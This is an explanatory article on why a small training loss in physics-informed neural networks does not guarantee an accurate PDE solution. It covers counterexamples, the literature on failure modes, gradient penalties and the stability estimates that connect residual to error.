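# Why a small training loss does not guarantee an accurate solution: neural networks trained on equation residuals, and the assumptions that close the gap

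## Residual minimisation, and the three quantities a guarantee must connect

A differential equation relates an unknown function to its rates of change. Scientists use such equations to describe heat, fluids, elastic solids and much else. Most have no solution that anyone can write as a formula, so people compute approximate solutions. One way is to take a neural network, a flexible function with many adjustable parameters, and adjust the parameters until the function nearly satisfies the equation. A network trained this way is called a physics-informed neural network, or PINN.

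A very simple equation will do for most of what follows:

y′(t) + y(t) = 0 for t between 0 and 1, with y(0) = 1.

The equation y′ = −y describes a quantity that shrinks at a rate equal to its present size. Every constant multiple of e^(−t) satisfies it, and the initial condition y(0) = 1 selects y(t) = e^(−t). Partial differential equations (PDEs), whose unknown depends on several variables, usually need boundary conditions too, such as the temperature along the edge of a metal plate.

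Suppose now that nobody knew the solution, and that someone proposed a network ŷ as a candidate. Software can differentiate a network exactly, so one can put ŷ into the equation and see what is left over. The leftover is the residual:

R(t) = ŷ′(t) + ŷ(t).

The residual of an exact solution is zero everywhere. Tahimi (2026), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, works through this equation by hand with a network of 22 parameters. Before training, the network has the value 0.1768 and the slope 0.5513 at t = 0.5, so its residual there is 0.7281. The true solution at that point is about 0.6065 and falling, so the network has both the value and the direction wrong. At t = 0 the network's value is −0.1210 instead of 1. The method is attractive because the residual can be calculated without knowing the true solution, e^(−t).

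Training needs a single number to push down. One picks finitely many points t₁, …, tₙ, called collocation points, averages the squared residual over them, and adds the squared mismatch in the initial condition with some weight λ:

L = (1/n) Σ R(tᵢ)² + λ (ŷ(0) − 1)².

With one collocation point at 0.5 and λ = 10, Tahimi's untrained network has a loss of about 13.1. An optimiser then changes the parameters in many small steps, each chosen to lower L. The method is the same for a PDE, but the loss has one sum over points inside the domain, another over points on the boundary and, if time is involved, a third over points at the starting time.

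The method goes back to the 1990s. Lagaris, Likas and Fotiadis (1998), in *Artificial Neural Networks for Solving Ordinary and Partial Differential Equations*, summed squared residuals over a grid and built the initial condition into the candidate. For the equation above, their candidate would be 1 + t·N(t), where N is a network, which equals 1 at t = 0 for any parameters. They trained on ten equally spaced points and checked the result at many others. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos (2017), in *DGM*, replaced the grid with fresh random points at every step, which let them solve problems in up to 200 dimensions, where a grid would need far too many points. Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis (2017), in *Physics Informed Deep Learning (Part I)*, gave the method its present name, physics-informed neural networks, and the journal version followed in 2019.

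The gap between loss and accuracy was apparent from the start of modern work on these methods. Sirignano and Spiliopoulos warned that the networks might not converge to the solution even if their objective tended to zero, and they proved convergence only for a particular class of equations under extra conditions. Raissi and colleagues observed empirically, but did not prove, that accuracy is good when the equation is well-posed with a unique solution, the network is expressive enough and there are enough collocation points.

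### Training loss, residual norm and solution error

Three different quantities are in play, and it is easy to slide from one to another. For the running example they are as follows.

| Quantity | Formula | Can one compute it without the solution? |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | (1/n) Σ R(tᵢ)² + λ(ŷ(0) − 1)² | Yes, exactly |
| Residual norm | √( ∫₀¹ R(t)² dt + λ(ŷ(0) − 1)² ) | In principle; in practice one estimates or bounds it |
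| Solution error | √( ∫₀¹ (ŷ(t) − e^(−t))² dt ) | No |

The training loss covers n points. The residual norm covers the whole interval. The solution error is what the user of the network cares about, and it is the one quantity that training never touches. (The loss is a squared quantity and the other two are not, so a fair comparison takes the square root of the loss.)

The literature has no settled names for these three quantities. De Ryck and Mishra (2024), in *Numerical analysis of physics-informed neural networks and related models*, use the terms training error, generalisation error and total error, where "generalisation error" means the residual norm. Other writers use "generalisation bound" for a bound on the solution error, so a theorem about the generalisation of PINNs may bound either quantity.

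In Tahimi's example, a small training loss did accompany an accurate solution. With 30 equally spaced collocation points and 15,000 passes of a standard optimiser, the loss fell from 12.13 to 6.273 × 10⁻⁶. The training used no values of the true solution, e^(−t). Tahimi then compared the network with that solution at 500 points. The relative error (the solution error divided by the size of the true solution) was 4.290 × 10⁻⁴, or about 0.04 per cent, and the largest error at any of these points was 5.038 × 10⁻⁴, near t = 0.26.

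The typical error was about 0.00028, roughly nine times smaller than the typical residual at the collocation points, which was about 0.0025. This is partly due to the equation. If e denotes the difference ŷ − y, then e′ + e = R, so the error builds up from the residual over time, but positive and negative stretches of the residual can cancel, and the equation damps old errors. Not every equation keeps the error this small relative to the residual. The comparison was also possible only because the solution was available. A user with a harder equation would have had only the loss, 6.273 × 10⁻⁶, and no solution to check the network against.

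### What "small" means

A norm is a way of giving a function a single size. Three of them matter here.

The uniform norm of a function is its largest absolute value anywhere on the domain. The L² norm is the square root of the integral of its square. This is a kind of average size, so a large value on a tiny stretch adds little to it. A Sobolev norm also includes derivatives. The simplest one on an interval is √( ∫ f² + ∫ (f′)² ), and higher-order versions include second and higher derivatives.

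The same function can have very different sizes in these norms. An example is a function on the interval from 0 to 1 that is zero except for a triangular spike of height 1 and base width 0.0003, with its corners very slightly rounded. Its L² norm is 0.01, its uniform norm is 1, and its Sobolev norm is about 115 because the sides of the spike have slopes of about ±6,700.

Adding this spike to e^(−t), away from t = 0, gives a candidate solution whose error in the L² norm is only 0.01. Its residual reaches several thousand, because the residual contains the derivative. De Ryck and Mishra point out that a network can likewise approximate a function closely in the uniform norm but oscillate so much that its derivatives are inaccurate and its residual is large. They therefore use Sobolev norms when they ask whether a network with a small residual exists.

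The statements "the network converges to the solution" and "the residual is small" are therefore each incomplete without a specified norm.

### The two steps, and a definition of success

An argument from a small training loss to an accurate solution needs two steps. The first must show that a small training loss, which is computed at finitely many points, implies a small residual norm over the whole domain. The second must show that a small residual norm implies a small solution error, so that a function that nearly satisfies the equation is also near its solution.

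The steps depend on different things. Whether the first step holds turns on the points and on how much the residual can vary between them; an average over 30 points is a good stand-in for an integral only if nothing dramatic happens in the gaps. The second step has nothing to do with sampling. According to De Ryck and Mishra, it depends first and foremost on the equation and only to a lesser extent on the class of models. What they hope for is an inequality of the form

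solution error ≤ C × (residual norm)^α,

with positive constants C and α that do not depend on the network. When α = 1 this is a stability estimate, and C is the stability constant.

*Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) combines both steps in one definition. The definition assumes that the equation has exactly one solution g. Let the hypothesis class F be the set of functions that training can produce, and let Eₙ be the training loss computed at n points. The pair (F, Eₙ) *soundly approximates* the solution if, for every sequence of functions f₁, f₂, … in F with Eₙ(fₙ) → 0, the functions fₙ converge to g in the chosen norm.

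Here n is both the index of the function and the number of points, so the hundredth function has to do well at a hundred points. For an initial value problem such as the running example, Mukherjee and colleagues define Eₙ as the largest residual at any of the n points. They measure the solution error by the maximum of the difference or the maximum of its derivative, whichever is larger.

The definition covers "every sequence" because an optimiser that stops at a small loss might have stopped at any function with that loss, not necessarily a good one. This is perhaps stricter than practice needs. Optimisers start from random parameters of modest size, and a class may fail the definition because of badly behaved functions that ordinary training would never come near. But that would have to be proved, and the definition avoids assuming it.

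In another respect the definition is weak. It concerns a limit, so it gives no error bound for a network trained on 30 points. It can also hold trivially. Suppose F contains only constant functions. For the running example with λ = 10, a constant c has the loss c² + 10(c − 1)², which is never below 10/11. No sequence of constants drives the loss to zero, so constants "soundly approximate" e^(−t) even though none of them is close to it. Soundness only limits the error when the loss tends to zero, and making the loss small is a separate problem.

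Sound approximation fails without further assumptions on the class of functions. Mukherjee and colleagues give a counterexample with functions that behave perfectly at every collocation point but badly in between. To rule this out, they assume the class is compact, which limits how varied its functions can be.

### Why finite elements come with a guarantee

Engineers have solved differential equations on computers for decades without this particular worry. The finite element method shows why. Take Poisson's equation in one dimension, −u″ = f on the interval from 0 to 1, with u = 0 at both ends. Multiply by a test function v that also vanishes at the ends, and integrate by parts:

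∫ u′v′ = ∫ f v.

The method cuts the interval into short pieces and looks for a continuous function uₕ, linear on each piece, that satisfies this identity for every test function v of the same piecewise-linear kind. Since uₕ is itself of that kind, one may choose v = uₕ, which gives ∫ (uₕ′)² = ∫ f uₕ. The right-hand side is at most the L² norm of f times the L² norm of uₕ, and a function that vanishes at both ends has an L² norm no larger than 1/π times that of its derivative. Therefore

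‖uₕ′‖ ≤ ‖f‖ / π,

where the bars denote the L² norm. This is a stability inequality, and it holds with the same constant for every mesh, however coarse or fine. Subtracting the identity for uₕ from the identity for u shows something further: among all piecewise-linear functions on the mesh, uₕ is the one whose derivative lies closest to u′ in the L² norm. To get a better answer, refine the mesh.

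Inside each piece, uₕ is a straight line, so its second derivative is zero and its pointwise residual is −f. Measured by a PINN's residual loss, even a very good finite element solution is therefore no better than the zero function.

Mukherjee and colleagues contrast classical methods, which pose the discrete problem in a form that brings a stability estimate with it, with neural solvers, which minimise a pointwise residual at finitely many points, a formulation that does not automatically come with one. Classical collocation also imposes the equation at chosen points, so the points alone do not explain the difference. Its only unknowns are the coefficients of a fixed list of basis functions, whereas a network's shape between the points is much less constrained.

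### Failing to reach a small loss is a different problem

PINNs can also fail because the loss never gets small. Raissi and colleagues conceded that they had no guarantee of reaching the lowest possible loss. In their tests on Burgers' equation, a standard model of shock formation, the relative error of a network with 100 initial and boundary points rose from 0.066 with 2,000 collocation points to 0.27 with 4,000, then fell to 0.00067 with 10,000. Their table lists the errors but not the losses, so it is unclear whether the inaccurate runs had stalled at a large loss or reached a small loss at the wrong function.

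Esteve-Yagüe, Tsai and Osher (2026), in *When does least-squares residual minimization solve a differential equation?*, separate the two problems. One of their examples is −u″ + u³ = 1 on the interval from 0 to 1, with u′ = 0 at both ends. The equation is well-posed, and its only solution is the constant u = 1. The candidate u = 0 has residual −1 everywhere, so the loss (here half the integral of the squared residual, with no sampling) is 1/2. If we add a small multiple of a function v that satisfies the boundary conditions, the residual changes to first order in proportion to −v″, and the loss in proportion to the integral of v″. That integral is v′(1) − v′(0), which is zero, so the gradient of the loss vanishes at u = 0 even though u = 0 does not solve the equation. This point is not a minimum, because the loss for a constant u = c is (1 − c³)²/2, which falls as c increases from zero. But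 an optimiser that follows the gradient has no direction to move in there.

Training can stall even for an equation without such spurious stationary points. For −u″ = 1 on the interval from −6 to 6, with u = 0 at both ends, Esteve-Yagüe and colleagues prove that the gradient of the exact loss over all admissible functions vanishes only at the solution. They then trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units for 100,000 iterations, drawing ten random points each time. The loss settled near 0.241, compared with 6 for the zero function. One possible cause is the activation function they used, whose second derivative has jumps. These jumps move as the parameters change, and the gradient computed from sample points omits the contribution of that movement, however many points one draws.

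De Ryck and Mishra's review of the field names training errors of this sort as a key bottleneck for the whole approach, so in practice the stalled loss may well be the more common complaint. The user can at least see that a loss is stuck at 0.241 and has reason to distrust the network, whereas a loss of 10⁻⁶ can occur whether the network is right or wrong.

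## Zero loss at the sample points, large errors between them

The first step, from a small training loss to a small residual norm, can fail completely. Mukherjee and colleagues show this with a function fₙ on the interval from 0 to 1. The function is zero at the points 0, 1/n, 2/n, …, 1. After each point except the last, it rises in a straight line to 1 over a distance of 2⁻ⁿ, stays at 1 until it is 2⁻ⁿ from the next point, and then drops back to zero. For n = 10, there are 11 points and each ramp is about 0.001 wide, so f₁₀ equals 1 on 98 per cent of the interval.

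We can use f₁₀ to construct a failed solution to the equation u′(t) = 0 with u(0) = 0, whose true solution is u = 0. Let û be the function that starts at zero and has slope f₁₀(t) at each t. Its residual is û′ = f₁₀. If the 11 marked points are the collocation points, the residual is zero at all of them, and û also satisfies the initial condition, so the training loss is exactly zero. But û(1) is the area under f₁₀. That area would be 1 without the ramps, and each of the 20 ramps removes a triangle of area 1/2048, so û(1) is about 0.990, while the true value is 0.

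A plot of û would look like a straight line of slope 1, but magnifying it would show a tiny flat spot at each sample point, where training measures the slope.

A check at t = 0.05 would expose this candidate, but adding points does not rule out others. With 21 points, f₂₀ gives another candidate with zero loss, and its value at t = 1 is 0.99998. In general û(1) = 1 − n/2ⁿ, so the error increases slightly as points are added. Given any finite set of points, one can construct a function that has zero loss on them and a large error.

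Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the construction, adding fₙ to the right-hand side and solving, works for any initial value problem. In the running example, the modified problem is ŷ′ + ŷ = f₁₀ with ŷ(0) = 1. If f₁₀ were 1 everywhere, the solution would be the constant 1, and the ramps in f₁₀ change the solution by less than 0.01. So ŷ has zero training loss but stays near 1 over the whole interval, while the true solution e^(−t) falls to 0.37.

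### Small networks can fail in the same way

These functions have corners, and the example does not involve a network. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *On the convergence of PINNs*, prove that the same failure can occur with quite small networks. Their networks use the activation function tanh, a smooth S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. As the weight p grows, tanh(pt) rises more steeply, and for very large p it is practically a jump.

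The first case is an object that friction slows down. Its position u satisfies m·u″ + γ·u′ = 0, where m is the mass and γ the friction coefficient. The starting position and speed are unknown, but there are n noisy measurements of the position. The training loss is the mean squared mismatch with the measurements plus the mean squared residual at the collocation points. Suppose that at least two of the measured values differ and that each hidden layer has at least n − 1 units. Then, for any number and placement of collocation points, there is a sequence of networks whose training loss tends to zero while the corresponding loss over the whole domain tends to infinity.

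The networks in the proof approach step functions. A constant position satisfies the equation because both of its derivatives are zero. A step function that passes through all the measured values and jumps between them therefore has zero residual except at the jumps, which can lie away from the collocation points.

For example, let m = γ = 1, let the measured values be −1 and 1, and suppose there is a single jump midway between two collocation points that are 0.1 apart. With t measured from the jump, let û(t) = tanh(200t). The residual is about 0.00066 in size at the two nearest collocation points, but the integral of its square is about 8.5 million. Doubling the weight p to 400 reduces the residual at those points to about 5 × 10⁻¹² and increases the integral eightfold. At a fixed distance from the jump, the residual shrinks exponentially as p increases, while the integral grows like p³.

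The second case has no measurements and is closer to what a PINN user does. A wire starts with a bump of heat in the middle, and its ends are held at temperature zero. The temperature obeys the heat equation, uₜ = uₓₓ, where subscripts denote derivatives in time and space, so the bump should spread out and fade as heat leaves through the ends. Doumèche and colleagues construct networks, with as few as four units per layer, that match the bump at time zero and then drop to zero along the whole wire before the time of the first collocation point. Zero temperature satisfies the heat equation, so the training loss again tends to zero, while the loss over the whole domain tends to infinity.

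A single tanh unit is enough to show this in the running example. The function ŷ(t) = 1 − tanh(300t) satisfies ŷ(0) = 1, and with 30 collocation points at 1/30, 2/30, …, 1 its loss is about 2 × 10⁻¹³. Tahimi's accurate network, with the same number of points, had a loss thirty million times larger. But ŷ is practically zero from t = 0.02 onwards, so its relative error there is close to 100 per cent. Adding a collocation point at t = 0 would make the loss large, because the residual of ŷ there is −299. It would not raise the loss of the earlier candidate that stays near 1, whose residual at t = 0 is zero.

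How the points are spread makes no difference to either proof. A grid, random points and the more evenly spaced "quasi-random" sequences all fail. Nor are the two equations special. The argument extends to every equation whose residual vanishes wherever the candidate is locally constant, and Doumèche and colleagues list advection, waves, Schrödinger's equation, Maxwell's equations and the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow among them. (The running example is not of this type, since a constant of 1 leaves a residual of 1. It fails anyway, because the constant zero leaves none.)

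All these networks need large weights. Doumèche and colleagues prove that the size of the parameters limits how large a network's derivatives can be, so a network with bounded weights cannot become arbitrarily steep. This is the reason for adding a penalty on the weights. However, the limit still allows large derivatives, because for second derivatives of a network with four hidden layers it grows as the ninth power of the parameter size, and no smaller power would be enough.

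### Three explanations for networks that fail in practice

The propositions establish that bad networks exist, but not that training produces them. The evidence on whether it does comes from a few simple equations on which PINNs are known to fail.

The most studied example is the convection equation, uₜ + β·uₓ = 0, which moves a profile at speed β without changing its shape. In the standard benchmark, x runs from 0 to 2π, the profile starts as sin x, and the values at the two ends must agree. The solution is sin(x − βt). Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, trained networks with four layers of 50 units on this problem. The relative error was about 1 per cent at speeds 1 and 10, but 75 per cent at speed 20 and 96 per cent at speed 40. The networks reproduced the motion only up to a certain time.

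Krishnapriyan and colleagues attribute the convection failures to optimisation. They plotted the loss around the trained networks and found a smooth surface at speed 1 and a jagged one at higher speeds, where the optimiser had become stuck at a very high loss. They also ruled out network size as the cause by training a network at a low speed, using its weights as the starting point for a slightly higher speed, and repeating the process. The same architecture then reached errors of 1, 2 and 5 per cent at speeds 20, 30 and 40. On this account, the networks failed because the loss never became small, not because of the gaps between sample points.

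In *Challenges in Training PINNs*, Rathore, Lei and colleagues (2024) studied why the loss is so hard to minimise. After training on the convection equation at speed 40, they found that the loss curves very steeply in some directions of parameter space and is almost flat in many others, mainly because of the differential operator in the residual. An optimiser that takes steps short enough for the steep directions makes hardly any progress along the flat ones. They also plotted the final error against the final loss for many networks and optimisers, with 10,000 collocation points. On convection, a loss of 10⁻³ went with an error of around 10 per cent, and a loss of 10⁻⁵ with an error of around 1 per cent. Because the loss is a squared quantity, one would expect a hundredfold drop in loss to go with a tenfold drop in error, as it did here, if the loss were a reliable measure of accuracy.

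The exceptions matter more for the first step than the rule does. Some networks had a loss close to zero but a relative error close to 100 per cent, especially on the reaction equation, uₜ = ρu(1 − u), which describes growth that levels off at 1. Rathore and colleagues plotted two of these failures, one for convection and one for reaction, and both networks matched the initial condition but were almost zero everywhere else. The researchers explain this by noting that a constant function can have no residual: any constant satisfies the convection equation, and the constants 0 and 1 satisfy the reaction equation. The zero function also satisfies the condition that the solution has equal values at the two ends. Such a network therefore has to violate the equation only in the transition from the initial profile to zero. The proof for the heat equation uses a function of the same shape.

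A second explanation is numerical precision. *FP64 is All You Need* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the real cause is the 32-bit arithmetic used in most machine learning, which keeps about seven significant digits. L-BFGS, the usual optimiser for PINNs, stops when it can no longer detect progress. With only seven digits, it can stop too early, far from the solution, even though no barrier separates it from the solution. When Xu and colleagues switched to 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about sixteen digits, the standard networks solved the benchmarks.

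Whether a final loss counts as small depends on the problem. A useful baseline is the loss of a network that outputs zero everywhere. This network violates only the initial condition, so its loss is the mean square of the initial profile, which is about 0.22 for the usual reaction benchmark. A run that ends near this value has barely improved on the baseline, and its loss is reason enough not to trust the solution.

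### Overfitting in trained networks

Andersen and Matsubara (2026), in *PINNs Failure Modes are Overfitting*, give the third explanation, the only one of the three that concerns the first step. A model overfits when it fits its training data, here the collocation points, well and everything else badly. Doumèche and colleagues had proved in 2023 that PINNs can overfit, and they cited four papers that had noticed the problem, so Andersen and Matsubara go too far in describing this cause as previously undiagnosed. Their paper adds a direct look at trained networks.

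Andersen and Matsubara used L-BFGS to train networks with four hidden layers of 128 units on a small grid of points. During training they also evaluated the loss on a much larger test set, which the optimiser never used, of 10,000 random points in the domain and 10,000 points for each boundary and initial condition. If both losses fall together, the network is learning to satisfy the equation across the domain, but if only the training loss falls, the network satisfies it only at the training points. They had not seen the two losses compared directly in the PINN literature, which is surprising because the comparison is routine elsewhere in machine learning.

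The first experiment used the convection equation at speed 50, with 400 points in the domain and 32-bit arithmetic. The network failed in the familiar way, outputting zero over most of the domain. The training loss fell smoothly, but the test loss stayed large. Andersen and Matsubara then plotted the residual along lines through the failed region. It was large along most of each line and dipped at the collocation points, roughly as the function fₙ does.

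The training loss was about 0.1. The paper calls this successful optimisation to a near-global minimum, and its abstract describes convergence to a wrong solution despite low loss. But a network that outputs zero everywhere has a loss of 0.5 on this problem (the mean square of sin x), only five times that of the failed run. Successful runs on the same equation reach 5 × 10⁻⁶ or lower, so a user who saw 0.1 would have had good reason to be suspicious. The experiment therefore does not show a large error with a training loss near zero.

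It is still evidence of overfitting. Suppose a candidate solution has equal values at the two ends of the spatial domain and is zero from t = 0.2 onwards. The convection equation transports errors without shrinking or amplifying them, so the missing wave at t = 0.2 must come entirely from the initial error and the residual up to then. The loss, with the residual measured over the whole domain, is therefore at least 0.5/1.2, or about 0.42. Such a function can have a training loss of 0.1 only if its residual is smaller at the collocation points than between them. The network in the experiment may not meet these conditions exactly, but its large test loss also suggests overfitting.

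The second experiment was aimed at the precision argument. The wave equation, uₜₜ = 4uₓₓ, describes a vibrating string, and Xu and colleagues had solved it in 64-bit arithmetic with a grid of 101 × 101 = 10,201 points. If overfitting is the cause of failure, fewer points should bring it back at any precision. Andersen and Matsubara kept the 64-bit arithmetic and cut the grid to 12 × 12 = 144 points. The network failed, and the residual again had dips at the collocation points. When they added a penalty that discourages overfitting, the same run on the same 144 points succeeded. (The captions of the relevant figures swap the names of the two equations. The text and the point counts in the appendix agree with each other.)

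So 64-bit arithmetic does not by itself prevent failure. The comparison between 144 and 10,201 points does not isolate the effect of the number of points, because the success on the large grid comes from Xu and colleagues, who used a different network. The argument relies mostly on the comparison with and without the penalty, which does not have this problem.

### The gradient penalty

At each collocation point, the penalty adds a term to the training loss that is proportional to the squared slope of the residual in space and time. Andersen and Matsubara likewise penalize the slope of the boundary mismatch along the boundary and the slope of the initial mismatch along the starting line. They call the method double PINN, after the older technique of double backpropagation.

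The function f₁₀ shows why this should help. It is zero at each marked point, but its slope right beside the point is 1024, so the penalty would be very large. The penalty stays low only if the residual is also small near each point.

Andersen and Matsubara compared this gradient penalty with two standard penalties on the convection equation at speed 50, all in 32-bit arithmetic. With the gradient penalty, the network reached the right solution after a little over 5,000 iterations. A penalty on the squares of the weights also worked, but it took longer and left a higher test loss. These two successes show that higher precision is not necessary on this problem. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights closed the gap between training and test loss, but the error stayed large because the optimiser could not make either loss small.

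The gradient penalty combined with 64-bit arithmetic gave the best results. The table compares them with the 64-bit results without a penalty. The errors are root-mean-square, relative to the size of the solution, and the point counts include the boundary and initial points.

| Equation | Points, no penalty | Error, no penalty | Points, with penalty | Error, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convection, speed 50 | 10,403 | 0.72% | 800 | 0.00054% |
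| Reaction | 10,403 | 5.0% | 456 | 0.0029% |
| Wave | 10,504 | 0.81% | 444 | 0.038% |
| Allen–Cahn | 10,504 | 5.5% | 4,396 | 0.036% |

On the reaction equation, PINNMamba, an earlier method with a more elaborate architecture, had an error of 2.1 per cent, lower than that of plain 64-bit training. The penalised network's error is much lower still. Computing the extra derivatives in theory doubles the computation per training step, but in the experiments, using fewer points and converging faster more than offset this increase.

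The penalty also applies only at the collocation points, a limit that the results do not show. The steep staircases from the friction example are nearly flat at those points, so they incur almost no penalty. For tanh(400t), the slope of the residual at the two nearest points is about 4 × 10⁻⁹. A sequence of networks can therefore drive the penalised loss to zero and still be wrong. The penalty evidently makes overfitting much less likely in ordinary training, but it does not guarantee the first step.

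### Where the dispute stands

The Allen–Cahn equation, a model of how two materials separate, is the only benchmark where Andersen and Matsubara accept the optimisation account. Its solution develops sharp interfaces, so they used a denser grid of 4,096 points. In 32-bit arithmetic the training and test losses stalled together, so the network had failed to fit the points rather than memorised them. Switching to 64-bit arithmetic fixed this without the penalty, as Xu and colleagues would predict. Late in the 64-bit run the test loss began to rise, which suggests some overfitting after the network had learned the solution. Adding the penalty gave the best result.

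The title of the 2026 paper therefore claims more than its experiments support. They show convincingly that a trained network can overfit its collocation points when there are few of them. A square grid of 400 points has only 20 points along the time axis, and the convection solution at speed 50 oscillates eight times over that axis, so the network has fewer than three points per oscillation. But the failures that started the debate also occurred on dense grids. Rathore and colleagues used 10,000 points and still saw some networks collapse to zero. Changing from 32-bit to 64-bit arithmetic also does not move the points, so if overfitting were the only cause, it is hard to see why that change alone should rescue a network on a dense grid.

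The explanations are compatible. On a sparse grid, a network can easily lower its loss by fitting each point separately. On a dense grid, this requires steeper functions and larger weights, and an optimiser may well stall, or stop early for lack of numerical precision, before it finds them. Researchers could largely distinguish these failures by taking a 32-bit network that has failed on 10,201 points and evaluating its residual at new points. A result close to the training loss would mean that the optimiser stalled, and a much larger one would mean that the network overfitted. Neither Xu and colleagues nor anyone else seems to have published a reply to Andersen and Matsubara so far.

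### Fresh points and resampling

A user can run the same check on any trained network by drawing new random points after training, computing the mean squared residual there, and comparing it with the training loss. In most of machine learning, someone has to collect and label a test set, but the residual can be computed anywhere, so new test points take almost no effort to produce.

Checking the residual at new random points works because training cannot have fitted the network to points drawn after it ended. For the function f₁₀, a single random point is usually enough, because it has a 98 per cent probability of landing where the residual is exactly 1. Doumèche, Biau and Boyer (2023), in *Convergence and Error Analysis of PINNs*, the first version of their paper, suggest using new points to monitor the difference between the training loss and the loss over the whole domain, and choosing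 the strength of a weight penalty accordingly. The error of the estimate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of points, so using four times as many points halves it.

That rate assumes that the squared residual does not vary too wildly, which fails in practice when the residual is very large in a very thin layer. The residual of the candidate 1 − tanh(300t) exceeds 0.01 on about 2 per cent of the interval, so a few hundred random points will almost certainly detect it. If the weight is one million instead of 300, that region shrinks to about 0.001 per cent of the interval, and 10,000 random points all miss it nine times out of ten. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a large weight, and inspecting the weights would reveal it. Still, a small residual at fresh points is only statistical evidence that the residual norm is small and does not give an upper bound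 on it.

The other defence that needs little extra computation is to draw new points at every training step, as Sirignano and Spiliopoulos did. The network then has no fixed set of points to overfit. For a smooth network, the average gradient over many random draws is the gradient of the loss over the whole domain.

Resampling the points at every step makes the loss fluctuate, which suits some optimisers better than others. L-BFGS, the optimiser that tends to do best on PINNs, estimates the curvature of the loss from the differences between successive gradients. If the points change at every step, those differences partly reflect the change of points. A compromise is to keep the points for a while and redraw them occasionally. Resampling also doesn't help a network that is stuck. The run on −u″ = 1 described earlier stalled even though it used new points at every iteration.

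Both defences address only the residual, which can be small even when the error is large. Doumèche and colleagues give an example. The equation is x·u′(x) = 0 for x between −1 and 1, with u(1) = 1, and its only differentiable solution is the constant 1. The candidate tanh(1000x) equals 1 at the right-hand end, to within rounding, but it is about −1 on nearly all of the left half of the interval, where the solution is 1. It climbs steeply near x = 0, but there the factor x in the equation is tiny, so the mean squared residual over the whole interval is only about 0.0002. Increasing the weight beyond 1000 makes the residual smaller still. Fresh points would measure this residual correctly, and training with resampled points would keep reducing it.

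## When the equation turns a small residual into a large error

Suppose now that the user knows the residual over the whole domain, so that the first step is no longer in doubt. Whether the network is accurate then depends on the equation. Take

u′ = a·u for t between 0 and T,

with a fixed starting value, and a candidate û that starts at that value. Its residual is R = û′ − a·û. Subtracting the equation for u shows that the error w = û − u satisfies

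w′ = a·w + R, with w(0) = 0.

At each moment the residual adds a little error, which then grows or shrinks at the rate a until the end of the interval. Adding up these contributions gives

w(t) = ∫₀ᵗ e^(a(t−s)) R(s) ds.

If the residual never exceeds r in absolute value, it follows that

|w(t)| ≤ r · (e^(aT) − 1)/a.

This is a stability estimate, with the error and the residual both measured in the uniform norm and a stability constant of (e^(aT) − 1)/a. A candidate solution whose residual equals r everywhere reaches the bound at t = T, so the constant cannot be made smaller.

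If r = 0.001 and T = 1, the error can reach 2.2 for a = 10 but stays below 0.0001 for a = −10. In the running example, where a = −1, the constant is 0.63, so Tahimi's network had to be accurate once its residual was small everywhere.

How serious an error of 2.2 is depends on the size of the solution. If u′ = 10u and u(0) = 1, the solution reaches 22,026, and the error is about 0.01% of that. The equation u′ = 10(u − cos t) − sin t with u(0) = 1 has the solution cos t, which never exceeds 1, but the network's error obeys the same equation as before. A network with a residual of 0.001 could therefore be off by more than twice the largest value of the solution.

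For Poisson's equation, a residual of the same size allows a much smaller error. Let −u″ = f on an interval of length 1, with u = 0 at both ends, and let the candidate satisfy the end conditions. The error w then satisfies −w″ = R, where the residual R is at most r in absolute value. The parabola p = r·x(1 − x)/2 satisfies −p″ = r, so the second derivative of p − w is R − r, which is never positive. Since p − w never curves upwards and is zero at both ends, it cannot be negative in between. The same argument applies to −w, so the error is at most the height of the parabola, r/8. A residual of 0.001 therefore allows an error of at most 0.000125.

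De Ryck and Mishra state the general principle in terms of operators. For a linear equation, the error solves the same equation with the residual as its source. A stability estimate therefore holds exactly when the inverse operator, which turns sources into solutions, is bounded. The estimate does not guarantee that a small error means a small residual. The survey *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) also gives a reverse inequality for an elliptic boundary value problem, but that inequality requires control of the second derivatives as well.

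The constants in published error bounds can be very large. For the Navier–Stokes equations in d dimensions, De Ryck and Mishra's bound on the squared error contains the factor exp(T(2d²G + 1)), where G is the largest velocity gradient of the true flow. With d = 3, G = 1 and T = 1, this factor is about 180 million. But a large constant may come from the proof rather than the equation. Their bound for the heat equation also grows exponentially with T, even without a heat source, although heat flow damps errors. On a wire of length 1 with its ends held at zero, the residual contributes an error of at most 1/π² times its L² norm, no matter how much time passes. To show that an equation itself amplifies residuals, one needs an example that attains the bound.

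### More than one solution

No stability estimate can hold if the equation has two solutions, because each has zero residual and they are a positive distance apart. A standard example is

u′ = √|u|, with u(0) = 0.

The equation y′ = √y with y(0) = 0 has the constant solution 0, but t²/4 is also a solution, since its derivative and its square root are both t/2. Infinitely many others stay at zero until some time c and then follow (t − c)²/4. Run backwards in time, and in suitable units, the equation describes the depth of water in a draining tank, and we can't tell when a tank emptied from the fact that it is empty now.

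A network can represent the zero solution exactly by setting its last layer to zero. If the user wanted t²/4, this network would have zero loss but still be wrong. Neither more points nor a better optimiser would change that, because both solutions satisfy the equation. The user has to supply another condition to determine which one is correct.

Problems in nonlinear mechanics often have several solutions. A ruler pressed from both ends can bend to either side, and each shape is an equilibrium. *Variationally correct physics-informed operator learning for nonlinear partial differential equations* (2026) proves that the residual is equivalent to the error near one chosen family of solutions, or branch, provided that the linearised equation is stable and the derivative of the residual does not change too abruptly. The loss does not select the branch, so the estimate helps a user who already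 has a candidate near the right solution, but it cannot be used to tell which solution the candidate is near.

### One solution, but no constant

The earlier example x·u′(x) = 0 with u(1) = 1 shows that uniqueness is not enough either. For the candidate tanh(px), we can calculate exactly how the residual and the error depend on p.

The residual is px·sech²(px), where sech is 1/cosh. Squaring it and substituting z = px gives

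∫₋₁¹ p²x² sech⁴(px) dx = (1/p) ∫₋ₚᵖ z² sech⁴(z) dz.

As p grows, the integral on the right tends to π²/9 − 2/3, about 0.43. (The identity (sech²)″ = 4 sech² − 6 sech⁴ and two integrations by parts reduce it to the integrals of sech² z and z² sech² z over the whole line, which are 2 and π²/6.) The integral of the squared residual is therefore about 0.43/p.

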